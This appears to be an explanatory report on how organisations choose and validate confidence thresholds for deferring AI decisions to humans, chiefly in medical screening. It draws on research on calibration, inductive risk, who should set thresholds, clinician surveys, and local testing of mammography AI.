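Chow's rule applies the same penalty to every review, whoever does it and whatever the case. Learning-to-defer methods also predict how well the person will do. When all errors are equally serious, the rule in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) is to defer if the person's chance of being right on the case is higher than the model's top probability. A system that is 80% sure should pass the case to a radiologist who gets 85% of such cases right, but keep it if the radiologist gets only 70% right. Chow's rule with *d* at 0.1 would send the case to the radiologist in both situations.

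To train such a system, developers need past cases that record both the true outcome and the person's own decision. One part of the system learns to predict the outcome, and another, the rejector, learns where the person does better. The person's overall accuracy isn't enough, because a radiologist who is excellent on fractures may be ordinary on small nodules.

People are often worth asking because they have information that the system lacks, but without that information the system may be unable to tell which cases to pass on. For example, a model might be right 80% of the time on a group of patients whose records look identical. Their doctor is right 95% of the time on the half she has known for years, but only 55% of the time on the others. The rejector, which decides which cases go to the doctor, can't distinguish the two halves. It has only her 75% average, so it keeps every case and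 the team is right 80% of the time. Passing on just the patients she knows would have raised that to 87.5%. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that a rejector without the person's information can't in general avoid this kind of loss. A partial remedy is to let doctors request cases themselves, since they can recognise the patients they know.

Most of these methods also assume that a person's error rate stays the same. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. This means the share of healthy women they wrongly flagged rose from about 17% to 28%. The paper's method gives the rejector a running record of whether the person's recent decisions were right, and it beat the standard version in tests with simulated experts. A hospital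 would struggle to keep such a record, because it would cover only deferred cases whose outcomes somebody had checked. The outcome of a mammogram can take a year to become clear, which is too late to detect a drop in accuracy during a single morning.

Deferral can also change how well people perform, because it changes which cases they see. In the invented hospital, 1% of all patients are ill, but 17% of those who reach a reader are ill. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays. A rarer class made up about 3% of the training images. When the methods passed on roughly 10% of all images, they passed on 38% to 48% of that class.

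The team then asked 226 people recruited online to each sort 150 pictures of galaxies into smooth and not smooth. When half the pictures were smooth, people classified the smooth ones correctly 72% of the time. When 90% were smooth, the figure was 62%. A follow-up analysis suggests that people expect a mixture, so after a long run of the same answer they start giving the other answer when they shouldn't. This is the reverse of a well-documented problem among airport screeners and mammogram readers, who tend to miss whatever is rare.

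The galaxy sorters were not professionals and got no feedback, so the effect may differ in size or direction in a clinic. But a hospital can't assume that its readers are as accurate on deferred cases as they were on the ordinary mix of patients, and it should measure their accuracy on the deferred cases. Pesenti and colleagues also suggest warning reviewers that the mix of deferred cases may be lopsided.

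### When confidence sorts cases correctly

A confidence band is useful only if the system is right more often on cases where its confidence is higher. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) proves that raising the threshold never lowers accuracy on the cases the system keeps if, and only if, no range of confidence is more accurate than the cases above it. An organisation can check this condition by sorting past cases into confidence ranges and looking for any range that violates it.

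Doku ran the check on 10,000 hospital stays that a model had assigned to care pathways. Accuracy rose steadily across five ranges of confidence, from 23% in the lowest to 94% in the highest, so the confidence scores ordered the cases soundly. But only 3% of stays had a confidence of at least 0.8, where accuracy was 93%, so a cutoff at that level would still have left nearly all the work to people.

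The check failed on film ratings, where Doku trained a model on early ratings and tested it on later ones. Confidence depended on how many past ratings the model had for a user and a film. Deferring the least confident 10% of predictions reduced the typical error from 1.027 to 1.021 rating points, but deferring 25% raised it to 1.035, worse than deferring none. Doku attributes this to changes in taste that made a long history a poor guide. Resetting the thresholds on recent data didn't help, because the confidence measure ranked the cases in the wrong order. Ranking them by how much five copies of the model disagreed worked much better. The error fell from 1.024 to 1.001 as deferral rose to 25%.

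Film ratings are weak evidence about medicine, and all of Doku's tests used past data. Still, a hospital that replaces its scanner could have a similar problem, because thousands of images from the old machine would support high confidence about images from the new one.

Whoever receives the deferred cases also has to be better at them. *System Switch* (2026) tested a fast model that passes its least confident decisions to a slower one. Selecting decisions to pass on by confidence beat selecting them at random only when the fast model's confidence was informative. When one well-trained fast model passed decisions to a weaker model, accuracy never rose above what the fast model achieved alone.

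Poor calibration can put cases in the wrong band even when the tool ranks them correctly. If the invented hospital's tool started reporting half the true risk, the 200 patients whose real risk was between 5% and 10% would score below 5%, and the hospital would close their cases. The number of ill patients whom nobody sees would rise from 8 to 22. The number of cases to read would fall from 550 to 350, so the fault would look like an improvement to a manager who watched only the workload. If someone noticed the fault, the hospital could correct for it by moving the lower limit to 2.5%.

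An average can hide the problem when it affects only one condition. If 2% of patients have a condition for which confidence is 40 percentage points too high, the average error across all patients rises by only 0.8 points. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites other researchers' finding that this kind of uneven calibration makes deferral harmful for under-represented conditions, even when the overall calibration error looks small.

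### Language models' stated confidence

Language models tend to be overconfident, especially on hard questions. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2025 and earlier. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were underconfident on easy question sets. When they had to guess a person's age at death to within a year, they gave themselves a 34% chance of being right on average, but the true chance was under 10%. Overconfidence on hard questions is a problem for deferral because hard cases are the ones a person most needs to see.

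Some later models do much better. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models and graded them by Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). A perfect score is 0, and someone who guesses at random among four options and states 25% confidence each time would average 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about level with the one human tester at 0.105. Five models did worse than the random guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model from the same generation as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.367. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. An organisation that switches to a cheaper model therefore has to test the new model's confidence, even if its answers seem good enough.

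A model can be far too confident and still rank cases in a useful order. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open problems in geometry that it rated itself at least 50% likely to solve. On the 87 problems that survived an audit, its average stated chance of success was 61.7%, but it solved 10.3%. It solved 4 of the 17 problems that it rated at 75% or more, and 5 of the other 70. The ratings would therefore have helped someone decide which problems to try first, but would have badly misled anyone who took 75% literally. A hospital whose model had the same pattern of confidence could use the ratings to order a queue, but not to decide which cases to close.

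Sometimes even ranking cases by confidence does not help. In *Answer or Defer?*, Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) asked eight openly downloadable models whether single images from brain scans showed a tumour or other gross abnormality. The images came from patients treated for glioma, a type of brain tumour, and from healthy volunteers. The researchers looked for a confidence threshold above which a model was wrong on at most 5% of the patients' images. They found none for any model, even though they could use the correct answers in the search. When they allowed 10% errors, the best model could answer for 24.4% of the images, and no other model could answer for more than 2.5%.

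One reason is that the models' confidence varied with the answer they gave, not with whether it was correct. Gemma-4-12B, the best of the eight at that 10% limit, had an average confidence of 0.969 when it correctly reported a tumour and 0.970 when it wrongly reported one. Rescaling the confidence scores can't fix this because it leaves the cases in the same order.

InternVL2.5-8B was right on about 96% of the healthy volunteers' images, so it would have met the 5% target without deferring any of them. On the patients' images, it missed 58% of those with an annotated abnormality. A hospital that tested it mainly on healthy people would have wrongly concluded that it needed no human review. The models tested were fairly small and were given one image at a time, and stronger ones may do better, but any model has to be tested on enough ill people to reveal its misses.

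### Missing data and uncertain cases

Two patients can both score 50% for different reasons. The system may have learned from very few patients like this one, so its estimate is little more than a guess. Alternatively, it may have learned from thousands, half of whom turned out to be ill, so 50% accurately reflects the information in the record. Researchers call uncertainty from a lack of data epistemic and uncertainty in the case itself aleatoric.

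Developers can get some idea of whether a model's uncertainty comes from a lack of data or from the case itself by training several copies of the model and comparing their scores. If five copies give a patient 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, the average is 50%, but the wide spread points to a lack of data. If they give 48%, 49%, 50%, 51% and 52%, the average is the same, but the uncertainty probably comes from the case. However, copies trained on one hospital's records share any gaps in those records, so their scores can agree even when data is lacking.

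A professional's response should depend on why the system is uncertain. When the system lacks data, a doctor may still have relevant experience. For example, a specialist who has treated a rare disease for 20 years can judge the case on its merits and give the system's score little weight. Once somebody has confirmed the outcome, the decision is also worth keeping as training data.

When the case itself is uncertain, a second look at the same scan by an equally good reader is unlikely to settle much. The doctor needs information that the scan doesn't contain, which could come from a biopsy, a blood test, a question to the patient or a repeat scan in three months. If none of these is available, or each carries too much risk, the doctor can't remove the uncertainty. The decision then depends on the harms and benefits, and the doctor can explain the odds to the patient and ask which error they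 would rather risk.

Change over time is harder to deal with, because a system can have plenty of data and still be wrong. Doku calls this contextual uncertainty. Staff may notice the cause before it affects any statistic, for example because they know the hospital replaced a scanner last week. They can question high scores from that machine, but the cases most at risk are those the system has closed, which staff do not see. Somebody therefore needs the authority to suspend the lower limit and send every case to a reader until the hospital has rechecked the scores.

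## Who should choose the values

Authority over a threshold could go to the supplier, the deploying organisation, the professional user, a regulator or independent board, or the person the decision affects. Technical skill alone does not determine who should choose, because whoever sets the threshold also decides how to weigh one kind of error against another. Philosophers of science debated such decisions long before medical AI existed.

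### Inductive risk

Inductive risk is the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that this risk makes ethical judgement part of science itself.

1. Scientists accept or reject hypotheses as part of their work.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough.
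3. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be.
4. How serious a mistake would be is an ethical question.

People should be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. This reasoning applies directly to a threshold, because it is the point at which a hospital treats the evidence of illness as strong enough to act on.

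One objection is that scientists can report a probability and leave the decision to others. Rudner replied that anyone who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that it is correct, so the same argument applies again. This reply is weaker than it looks. A supplier has to decide when an estimate of 12% is reliable enough to show to a doctor, but it can do that without knowing exactly how much harm a missed tumour does, whereas a hospital that closes the case has to take a view on that harm.

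*Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) argues that value judgements enter before anyone calculates a probability. Its main example is a 1978 study of whether dioxins, a group of pollutants, cause cancer in rats. Pathologists evaluated the same slides of rat livers in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and their tumour counts differed each time. In 1990 seven pathologists could not agree and resorted to majority votes. Pathologists who classify borderline growths as harmless risk leaving the public exposed to a dangerous chemical, while those who classify them as cancer risk burdening industry with needless regulation. A regulator who reads only the final tumour rates cannot tell how the pathologists classified these growths.

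If doctors labelled doubtful growths as cancer in a medical AI tool's training images, the tool will give higher scores, and a 10% threshold will send more people for tests. A supplier that sells scores without a threshold has therefore made some value judgements, and it should at least tell buyers how it handled doubtful cases.

The argument is still used, although philosophers have disputed Rudner's version. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's reasoning was flawed but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies the idea to a contest in predicting people's life outcomes. Wrongly concluding that such outcomes are hard to predict could make policy less effective, while the opposite error could harm the people the policies are meant to help. *Reporting on Decision-Making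 Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019) argues that a doctor, judge or manager who relies on a system should know when somebody has made such a choice in setting it up.

Who should choose the values depends on what each party knows, what it stands to gain and who suffers from its mistakes.

### The supplier

The supplier's claim to set the threshold rests on its knowledge of the model. It has usually tested the model on more cases than any one buyer has, and it knows when an update has changed what a score means. If a trial tested one particular threshold, buyers who use that threshold can rely on the trial's results more directly than buyers who pick their own. A small clinic with no data analyst might well choose a worse threshold than the supplier would.

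The threshold formula uses values for how bad each kind of error is, and those values depend on what each buyer does with a case. *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* tested software that withholds an answer when it is unsure. Withholding answers on 1.8% of scans reduced the error rate on the rest by 1.16 percentage points. This has almost no downside if a radiologist would have read the withheld scans anyway. If the hospital has to scan those patients again, the lower error rate may not justify the repeat scans. Two hospitals could therefore need different settings for the same software.

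*Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) includes test questions for AI models that leave out a cost needed for the decision. One question, about a student who may drop out, gives the cost of failing to help a student who then leaves and mentions that helping takes about 45 minutes, but does not give the cost of helping a student who would have stayed. The correct answer is to report a probability, point out the missing cost and make no decision. A supplier that does not know its buyers' costs is in the same position.

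Developers often fix a value anyway. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes Decision2Care, an AI agent that investigates and diagnoses emergency patients. The agent orders a laboratory test when it estimates a probability of at least 0.5 that the test is needed, and it applies the same rule to each part of the physical examination. This rule treats ordering an unneeded test as equally bad as missing a needed one, whatever the test. But the agent logs every probability and the rule it applied, so a hospital could see which decisions a different value would have changed.

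Suppliers can fairly reply that software must come with some default setting. They could meet the objection by stating the assumption about costs behind that default, so that each buyer can see whether it fits.

### The deploying organisation

The deploying organisation knows what happens to flagged cases, how many staff can review them and, if it keeps records, how often the system is wrong. It also chose to use the system, so it cannot reasonably deny responsibility for the threshold. *When Is It Safe to Introduce an AI System Into Healthcare?* makes those who implement a system responsible for judging whether its risks and benefits are justifiable and fairly distributed.

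The organisation may save money by choosing badly. Suppose each review costs the invented hospital £50. Raising the threshold from 10% to 20% removes 200 reviews and saves £10,000, but it also leaves 28 more ill patients unflagged. The hospital records the saving this year, but some of the harm may appear years later and at another hospital.

In criminal justice, the incentive can be the opposite. *Machine Learning Fairness in Justice Systems* (2020) observes that people deciding without a tool sometimes have an incentive to intervene too much, because many small harms to separate individuals may seem preferable to one large harm to the whole community. British police chiefs may have felt a similar pressure when they reversed an increase in the face-search threshold after forces complained of lost leads.

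These incentives are a reason to supervise the organisation, but it should still make the choice because nobody else has its information. Supervision could usefully include making it publish the ratio of harms behind its threshold. A 20% threshold, for example, implies that missing an ill person is only four times as bad as testing a healthy one. Many patients would have a view on that ratio, though few could dispute the percentage alone.

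### The professional user

One view is that each doctor should be free to set their own threshold. A doctor who has to answer for a decision has a good claim to control the standard behind it. Doctors also know their patients, and a threshold that seems sensible for a whole hospital may be wrong for the people in one clinic.

Similar patients would then get different treatment. Suppose half the invented hospital's patients, chosen at random, see doctors who use a threshold of 5%, and the other half see doctors who use 20%. A patient who scores 12% gets a test from the first group of doctors but not from the second.

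| | Patients flagged | Ill patients found |
|---|---|---|
| Half the doctors use 5%, half use 20% | 350 | 71 |
| All doctors use 10% | 350 | 78 |

The hospital does the same number of tests in both cases but finds seven fewer ill patients when the doctors use different thresholds, because some test patients who score 6% while others don't test patients who score 15%.

Doctors sometimes disagree for good reasons. If a patient is frail and surgery is unusually dangerous, the doctor should take that into account, but an override in that one case is enough. When doctors disagree because of their own attitudes to risk, patients have no obvious reason to accept the attitude of whichever doctor they happen to see. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* argues that AI offers a chance to make such values explicit, when they might otherwise stay unspoken or be controlled solely by medical professionals.

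### Regulators and independent boards

An outside body doesn't have to pay for reviews, and it can make decisions on similar cases consistent across a whole country. Slides from BCS, Britain's professional body for computing, describe how the National Osteoporosis Guideline Group does this for fragile bones, with treatment thresholds that vary by age. Under a rule that any doctor in the country can apply, a person up to the age of 70 counts as high risk if their fracture risk matches that of a woman of the same age who has already had a fracture.

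A national body cannot know how many radiologists each hospital has, and it may still be reviewing one version of the software when the supplier releases the next. A single national threshold would also not guarantee equal treatment. If one hospital's tool reports half the true risk, a national threshold of 10% corresponds to a true risk of 20% there.

A board could avoid much of this by setting the ratio of harms and letting hospitals choose the threshold score. If it ruled that finding an ill patient is worth between nine and 19 false alarms, hospitals with well-calibrated tools could choose any threshold from 5% to 10%. Hospitals with poorly calibrated tools would have to correct their scores first. The ruling would still apply after a software update, because it is based on harm to patients rather than on the model's scores.

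*The AI inversion model* proposes that ethics committees within institutions set the values, so that intensive care and elective surgery could have different ones. The paper's own thresholds of 0.45 and 0.55 are placeholders. A hospital committee would know more about local conditions than a national body, but it might also answer to the managers who pay for the reviews.

### The affected person

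The patient bears the consequences of a missed cancer or a needless operation, and a competent adult can already refuse treatment that a doctor recommends. If patients weigh these two errors differently, a single threshold imposes someone else's weighting on them. According to Stanford HAI, a university AI research institute, the ethicist Kathleen Creel and her co-authors conclude in a commentary that medical AI should put the patient's values first.

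The BCS slides show how two reasonable patients could choose differently given the same facts. One option gives a 40% chance of living 12 years and a 60% chance of living three, an average of 6.6 years. The alternative averages 6.4 years, but its worse outcome is four years, so a cautious patient might well prefer it.

A hospital could ask patients about such attitudes before screening and convert their answers into personal thresholds. But many patients have no settled view, so the hospital would need a default, which someone else would have to choose. Personal thresholds also affect other patients when staff are short, because someone who insists on a scan at a score of 1% may take a slot from someone who scores 15%.

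Giving people the raw numbers is not a complete answer either. Birch (2023), in *Medical AI, Inductive Risk, and the Communication of Uncertainty*, discusses brain-injured patients who do not outwardly respond to speech but whose brain activity may show a response. AI tools that look for this response in electrical recordings of the brain have high false discovery rates, meaning many of their positive results are wrong. Birch argues that quoting those rates to a family may confuse, alarm and mislead them. He proposes that the tool report the strength of the evidence, and that clinicians combine this with a patient-specific estimate and express the result in standard wording. This would give the family a clearer basis for judgement, but it would leave a good deal of interpretation to professionals.

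Patients may not want to choose the threshold themselves. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Care*, a review of patients' values, found that patients want AI to support doctors, not replace them, and want clinicians and regulators to oversee it. These preferences fit better with giving patients seats on a board than with asking each patient to set a threshold.

The case for letting the affected person decide mostly fails outside medicine. A suspect would choose a threshold at which the police never make an arrest. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) points out that failing to detain a dangerous defendant puts other people at risk, so somebody has to weigh the defendant's claims against theirs. The defendant should have a say in how those claims are weighed but cannot make the final decision.

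### A survey of American prescribers

*The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) provides the fullest evidence on whom clinicians would choose. It reports a survey of 136 American prescribers about AI agents that prescribe without a clinician reviewing each decision. Of those surveyed, 75% were physicians and most of the rest were nurse practitioners. Utah is already piloting an agent that handles renewals for 192 drugs.

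No more than 5% of respondents supported the idea for new prescriptions or for refills of high-risk drugs. Support reached 23.5% only for refills of low-risk drugs for patients without complex conditions.

The researchers then described an agent that stops and sends a case to a clinician when its confidence falls below a threshold. About 67% of respondents said they would not permit AI agents to prescribe without this safeguard. That figure probably overstates support for it, because the question offered no answer for people who would not permit such agents at all. Respondents also rated safety on a scale where 3 meant as safe as an agent that never asks for review. The average rating was 3.71 for an agent with calibrated confidence and 2.06 for one without.

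Asked who should have primary responsibility for setting the threshold, respondents gave no party a majority.

| Preferred threshold-setter | Share |
|---|---|
| Regulator, regulator with clinician review, independent clinical board or multistakeholder body, combined | 59.5% |
| AI company | 5.3% |
| All other answers, including hospitals and the reviewing clinician | 35.2% |

The 59.5% is less of a consensus than it appears, because a national regulator and a board that includes patients are very different bodies, and a person who chose one might object to the other. A regulator with clinician review was not an option on the questionnaire, so it presumably came from written-in answers. Respondents were asked for one primary party, so the question was poorly suited to measuring support for sharing the job. The clearest result is the rejection of AI companies, which only about seven people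 chose.

When an agent handed over a case, respondents wanted different information depending on why it was unsure. If several drugs were defensible, 71% wanted a summary of the options and 15% wanted only the patient's clinical data. If the agent had seen few similar patients, 37% wanted the summary and 47% wanted only the data.

The survey also described four cases in which an agent issued a new prescription and the patient had a serious reaction. Respondents rated, from 0 to 5, how responsible the AI company, the regulator, the health system, the clinician and the patient were. The researchers compared the average rating for the three organisations with the average for the two individuals.

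| What happened | Agent's confidence | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| The agent did not state its confidence or ask for review | Low | Organisations more responsible than individuals |
| The agent did not state its confidence or ask for review | High | The same, with the AI company 0.29 points higher than at low confidence |
| The agent stated its confidence and asked for review, and the clinician agreed and recorded why | Low | Organisations more responsible, but less clearly |
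| The agent stated its confidence and asked for review, and the clinician agreed and recorded why | High | Organisations more responsible, with the clinician 0.16 points lower than at low confidence |

Respondents held the patient least responsible in every case, even though the patient had consented to the use of AI. This lowers the average for individuals, so the comparison does not show that respondents held clinicians less responsible than each organisation. LaRocco and colleagues note an exception to the general pattern when the agent asked for review.

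The paper concludes that clinicians accept more responsibility when the agent discloses its uncertainty and they can exercise judgement. The survey supports this only indirectly, because three things changed between the first two cases and the last two: the agent disclosed its confidence, it asked for review, and the clinician agreed with it. Any of these changes could have affected the ratings. The differences of 0.29 and 0.16 points are also small and come from exploratory comparisons.

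Most respondents worked in one university-associated hospital system, and LaRocco and colleagues expect that people with negative views were more likely to take part. The researchers also did not test whether clinicians would accept responsibility when they had too little time to get to know a case. Clinicians also have an interest in the answer, since several wrote that they feared being blamed for AI mistakes, and one would never want to use AI if clinicians were responsible at all.

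### Interviews on who answers for outcomes

In interview studies, clinicians are more willing to accept responsibility, though the questions concern outcomes in general, not thresholds. For *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, Nouis, Uren and Jariwala (2025) interviewed 28 clinicians, six AI developers and six administrators at one NHS trust. Of these 40 people, 28 thought that clinicians should bear primary responsibility for patient outcomes and 23 thought that developers or the institution should share it, so at least 11 held both views. One doctor who signs treatment orders asked "how much of that blame falls on the developers" when the AI's advice is wrong. A developer wondered whether a wrongly prioritised patient would count as the user's error or the algorithm's.

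The trust had some of the records needed to answer such questions. An administrator said staff logged each recommendation and whether anyone overrode it, but clinicians worried that these logs were not used in the trust's investigations of serious incidents. The study included no patients, and some junior staff spoke in groups with senior colleagues, which may have discouraged dissent.

Yousefi Dahka and Koivumäki (2026) interviewed four doctors and five AI experts in Finland for *Bridging perspectives*. Most in both groups thought that clinicians should answer for final decisions. Some of the experts added that developers had to define what the tool was for and train people to use it within those limits, or responsibility could shift back to the developers. One doctor described a project in which the hospital had to do the testing and implementation without support from the supplier.

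*Anticipating Moral and Economic Considerations, Opportunities, and Potential Frictions for AI* (Schilder, Keyser and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch workshop in which 17 people, including radiologists, patient representatives and company staff, imagined radiology in 2040. Participants thought policymakers should set legal and ethical limits, companies should build products within them, and clinicians should have ultimate responsibility for patients. They thought AI would probably make fewer mistakes than a radiologist, but that a radiologist who reached a wrong conclusion should not be able to use its output as an excuse.

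These studies are small, but they suggest a mismatch. Clinicians expect to be held responsible for the outcome, while most respondents to the American survey would have someone else set the threshold.

### Dividing the choice

The three parties can divide the job according to what each knows. The supplier states the range in which its scores are valid, the organisation chooses a threshold within that range on professional advice, and the professional decides each case. In the invented hospital, the supplier might report that its scores are well calibrated from 3% to 40%. The hospital's doctors and managers choose 10% and record that this assumes a ratio of nine to one and requires 350 reviews. A doctor then decides what to do for each of the 350 patients. Clinical teams at the Toronto children's hospital where Yan and colleagues work already choose thresholds in a similar way.

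The scheme can go wrong at the first step, when the supplier sets the "valid range". The supplier can test where its scores are reliable, but if it also excludes thresholds because it thinks they produce too many false alarms, it is weighing harms it does not know.

Whoever prepares the options can also influence which threshold is chosen. Yan and colleagues show clinical teams options that include the threshold from the Youden index and thresholds that produce two or three alerts for each true case. A team that would accept ten alerts for each true case needs to see that option too, and may not think to ask for it.

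The organisation's financial interest is a more serious problem, because the professionals who advise it are often its own employees. An outside board that included patients could limit the ratio. If it ruled that finding an ill patient is worth at least nine false alarms, the hospital could not set its threshold above 10%. A hospital with staff for only 150 reviews, and so needing a threshold of 20%, would have to hire people or openly ask for an exemption.

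Dividing the job also makes it easier to avoid blame. After a missed cancer, the supplier can say the threshold was within the range it allowed, the hospital can say doctors advised it on the threshold, and the doctor can say the system never flagged the patient. The organisation therefore needs to make one named person accountable for the threshold through its internal sign-off.

*From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* recommends recording and analysing overrides, since a pattern may reveal patients' preferences, obstacles in the workflow or errors in the model. But these doctors see only the flagged patients, so they can override the model only by sending people home. Their overrides can only be evidence that the threshold is too low, and a hospital that relied on them would tend to raise it and miss more ill patients. A random sample of 500 unflagged patients would include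 only about one who is ill, because there are just 22 among the 9,650. The hospital would learn more by tracing patients who later turned out to be ill and looking up their original scores.

The scheme is weakest where the professional does not work for the affected person. A doctor can use an override to bring a patient's wishes into the decision, but a police officer does not represent the suspect, and a loan officer works for the bank. In those settings, an outside body has to protect the affected person's interests when the organisation sets the threshold, because nobody has that job when the professional makes the final judgement.

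## How an organisation tests, approves and changes a threshold

A named person can answer for a threshold only if somebody has tested it on the organisation's own cases. The evidence for a supplier's default comes from other places, and the same value can produce very different results in a new one.

### Why a supplier's default can fail

*Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance in Breast Cancer Screening* (de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of a commercial AI system on past scans from a regional screening programme in the UK. At the supplier's threshold, the system would have recalled 48.3% of the women for further tests. Calibrating the threshold on local scans cut this to 13.0%. Recall rates also roughly tripled after a software upgrade to the mammography machines, not to the AI system.

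*AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026), a Swiss study, helps to explain how a machine can have this effect. It tested one AI product on 22,673 past mammograms from a programme that used machines from three manufacturers. The product scores each scan from 0 to 100, and the median score was 10 on Siemens machines, 8 on GE and 3 on Philips. After adjustment for age, breast density and medical history, Philips scans still scored about ten points lower on average, so differences between the women do not explain the gap. An executive at the supplier said that the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, so the system may have been trained on too few from Philips.

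The researchers used the Youden index to choose a single threshold of 23 for all the scans, and then a separate one for each type of machine.

| Machine | Scans | Flagged at 23 | Own threshold | Flagged at own threshold | Detected cancers missed at 23 | Missed at own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 11,773 | 23.5% | 37 | 12.9% | 2 of 62 | 4 of 62 |
| Philips | 5,764 | 5.0% | 16 | 8.4% | 12 of 33 | 8 of 33 |
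| GE | 5,136 | 22.7% | 30 | 17.2% | 2 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| All | 22,673 | 18.6% | | 12.7% | 16 of 115 | 14 of 115 |

The "detected cancers" are those that radiologists had found at screening. With separate thresholds, the AI flagged nearly a third fewer scans overall and caught two more of these cancers. On Siemens machines, however, it flagged about 1,250 fewer scans with the higher threshold but missed two more cancers. On Philips machines, it still missed nearly a quarter of the cancers with the lower threshold, and Blum and colleagues suggest that some machines may need to be used without AI.

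These thresholds may perform less well in practice, because the researchers chose and tested them on the same scans, which tends to overstate performance. Even after the reduction, the system flagged twice as many scans as the 6.3% that radiologists had referred to a joint meeting in ordinary practice. The Youden index also weighted one missed cancer the same as 244 false alarms on GE machines but 158 on Siemens machines, because cancer was rarer among the women whom the programme scanned on GE machines. A screening service would find it hard to justify that difference to the women concerned.

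Default thresholds sometimes work. In *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2025) tested an AI product from Lunit, which funded the study, on 600 NHS cases. At Lunit's recommended threshold of 10 out of 100, the AI flagged 88.7% of the breasts with cancer, about the same as the human readers' average of 87.5%. It wrongly flagged 12.6% of the breasts without cancer, compared with 20.8% for the readers.

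Those cases came from a quality-assurance test that deliberately uses difficult scans, and 27% of the breasts contained cancer. Lowering the threshold to 4.5 would have caught 11 more cancers and added about 73 false alarms, or roughly seven for each extra cancer. In the Swiss programme, about six women in every 1,000 had cancer. If the AI's error rates stayed the same there, the lower threshold would add around 400 false alarms for each extra cancer. A screening clinic can therefore use a test set with a high proportion of cancers to compare an AI system with human readers, but not to predict how many women it will recall at a given threshold.

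In *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026) pooled 14 studies covering 1.2 million examinations. On average, an AI system had an 89% chance of scoring a random scan with cancer higher than a random scan without it, but they estimated that this figure could be anywhere from 73% to 96% in a new setting. They concluded that each programme still needs local validation. A clinic could not set its threshold from this figure even if it were stable, because it depends only on the order of the scores. If every score halved, the figure would stay the same, but a fixed threshold would flag far fewer women.

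### Choosing a threshold from local data

PREDICT, the programme that Yan and colleagues run at the Toronto children's hospital, begins work on a project before a model is built. Each project needs a clinician who will champion it, a steering group from several professions and an expectation that knowing a patient's risk would change the patient's care. The programme originally asked clinicians to fill in a standard form, but many knew too little about machine learning, so a data scientist now completes it with them.

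The team then tests the model on past patients, and small details can make these tests misleading. For example, a nurse may take a patient's temperature at 8:00 but not enter it in the record until 9:30. A test that uses this reading to make a prediction at 9:00 gives the model information it would not have on the ward. Yan and colleagues therefore use the time each reading was entered.

Next, clinicians choose a threshold from the programme's table of alerts, hits and misses. In the published example, a hypothetical model predicts which patients may die, and its alerts could prompt a palliative care consultation. A threshold of 0.586 produces about seven alerts a month, and 0.192 produces about 49. A specialist team with few free appointments may be able to handle only about seven if every alert goes straight to it. About 49 may be manageable if the patient's usual doctors check each alert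 first, but this gives those doctors extra work. The hospital therefore has to decide who will respond to the alerts before it chooses a threshold, and both groups of doctors need a say.

The table's layout can hide how its third option, 0.182, compares with the other two. Over ten months, lowering the threshold from 0.586 to 0.192 finds 115 more patients and adds about 2.7 false alarms for each. Lowering it again to 0.182 finds eight more and adds about 2.3 for each. A team that accepts 0.192 therefore has no obvious reason to refuse 0.182, although eight patients are too few to be sure. A column for the extra false alarms per extra patient found, or for net benefit, would make this easier to see.

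PREDICT also compares results by sex, age, language and neighbourhood income, and may use different thresholds for different groups if the comparison raises concerns. The programme cannot compare results by race or ethnicity because the hospital's records do not include them.

Another useful test is to have an expert review cases near the cut-off. If the invented hospital moved its threshold from 10% to 5%, the change would affect only the 200 patients who score between those values, 14 of whom are ill, so an expert could review every affected case. The expert should not know the scores, since they could influence the verdict. This review cannot find patients whom the tool has wrongly scored close to zero, so the hospital still has to trace missed cases afterwards.

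### Silent running and monitoring

In a silent trial, the system scores live patients but does not show the results to the people who treat them. At PREDICT, the clinical team decides when the results are good enough for the system to go live. The length of the trial depends on how common the outcome is and how long it takes to appear.

A short trial can confirm how many alerts to expect and reveal a broken data feed, but it gives much weaker evidence about missed cases. In the hypothetical palliative care example, about 20 patients a month had the outcome. If the model caught 15 of 20 in a one-month trial, its long-run catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 91%. If the model predicts death within six months, the hospital also has to wait six months to check some of the predictions.

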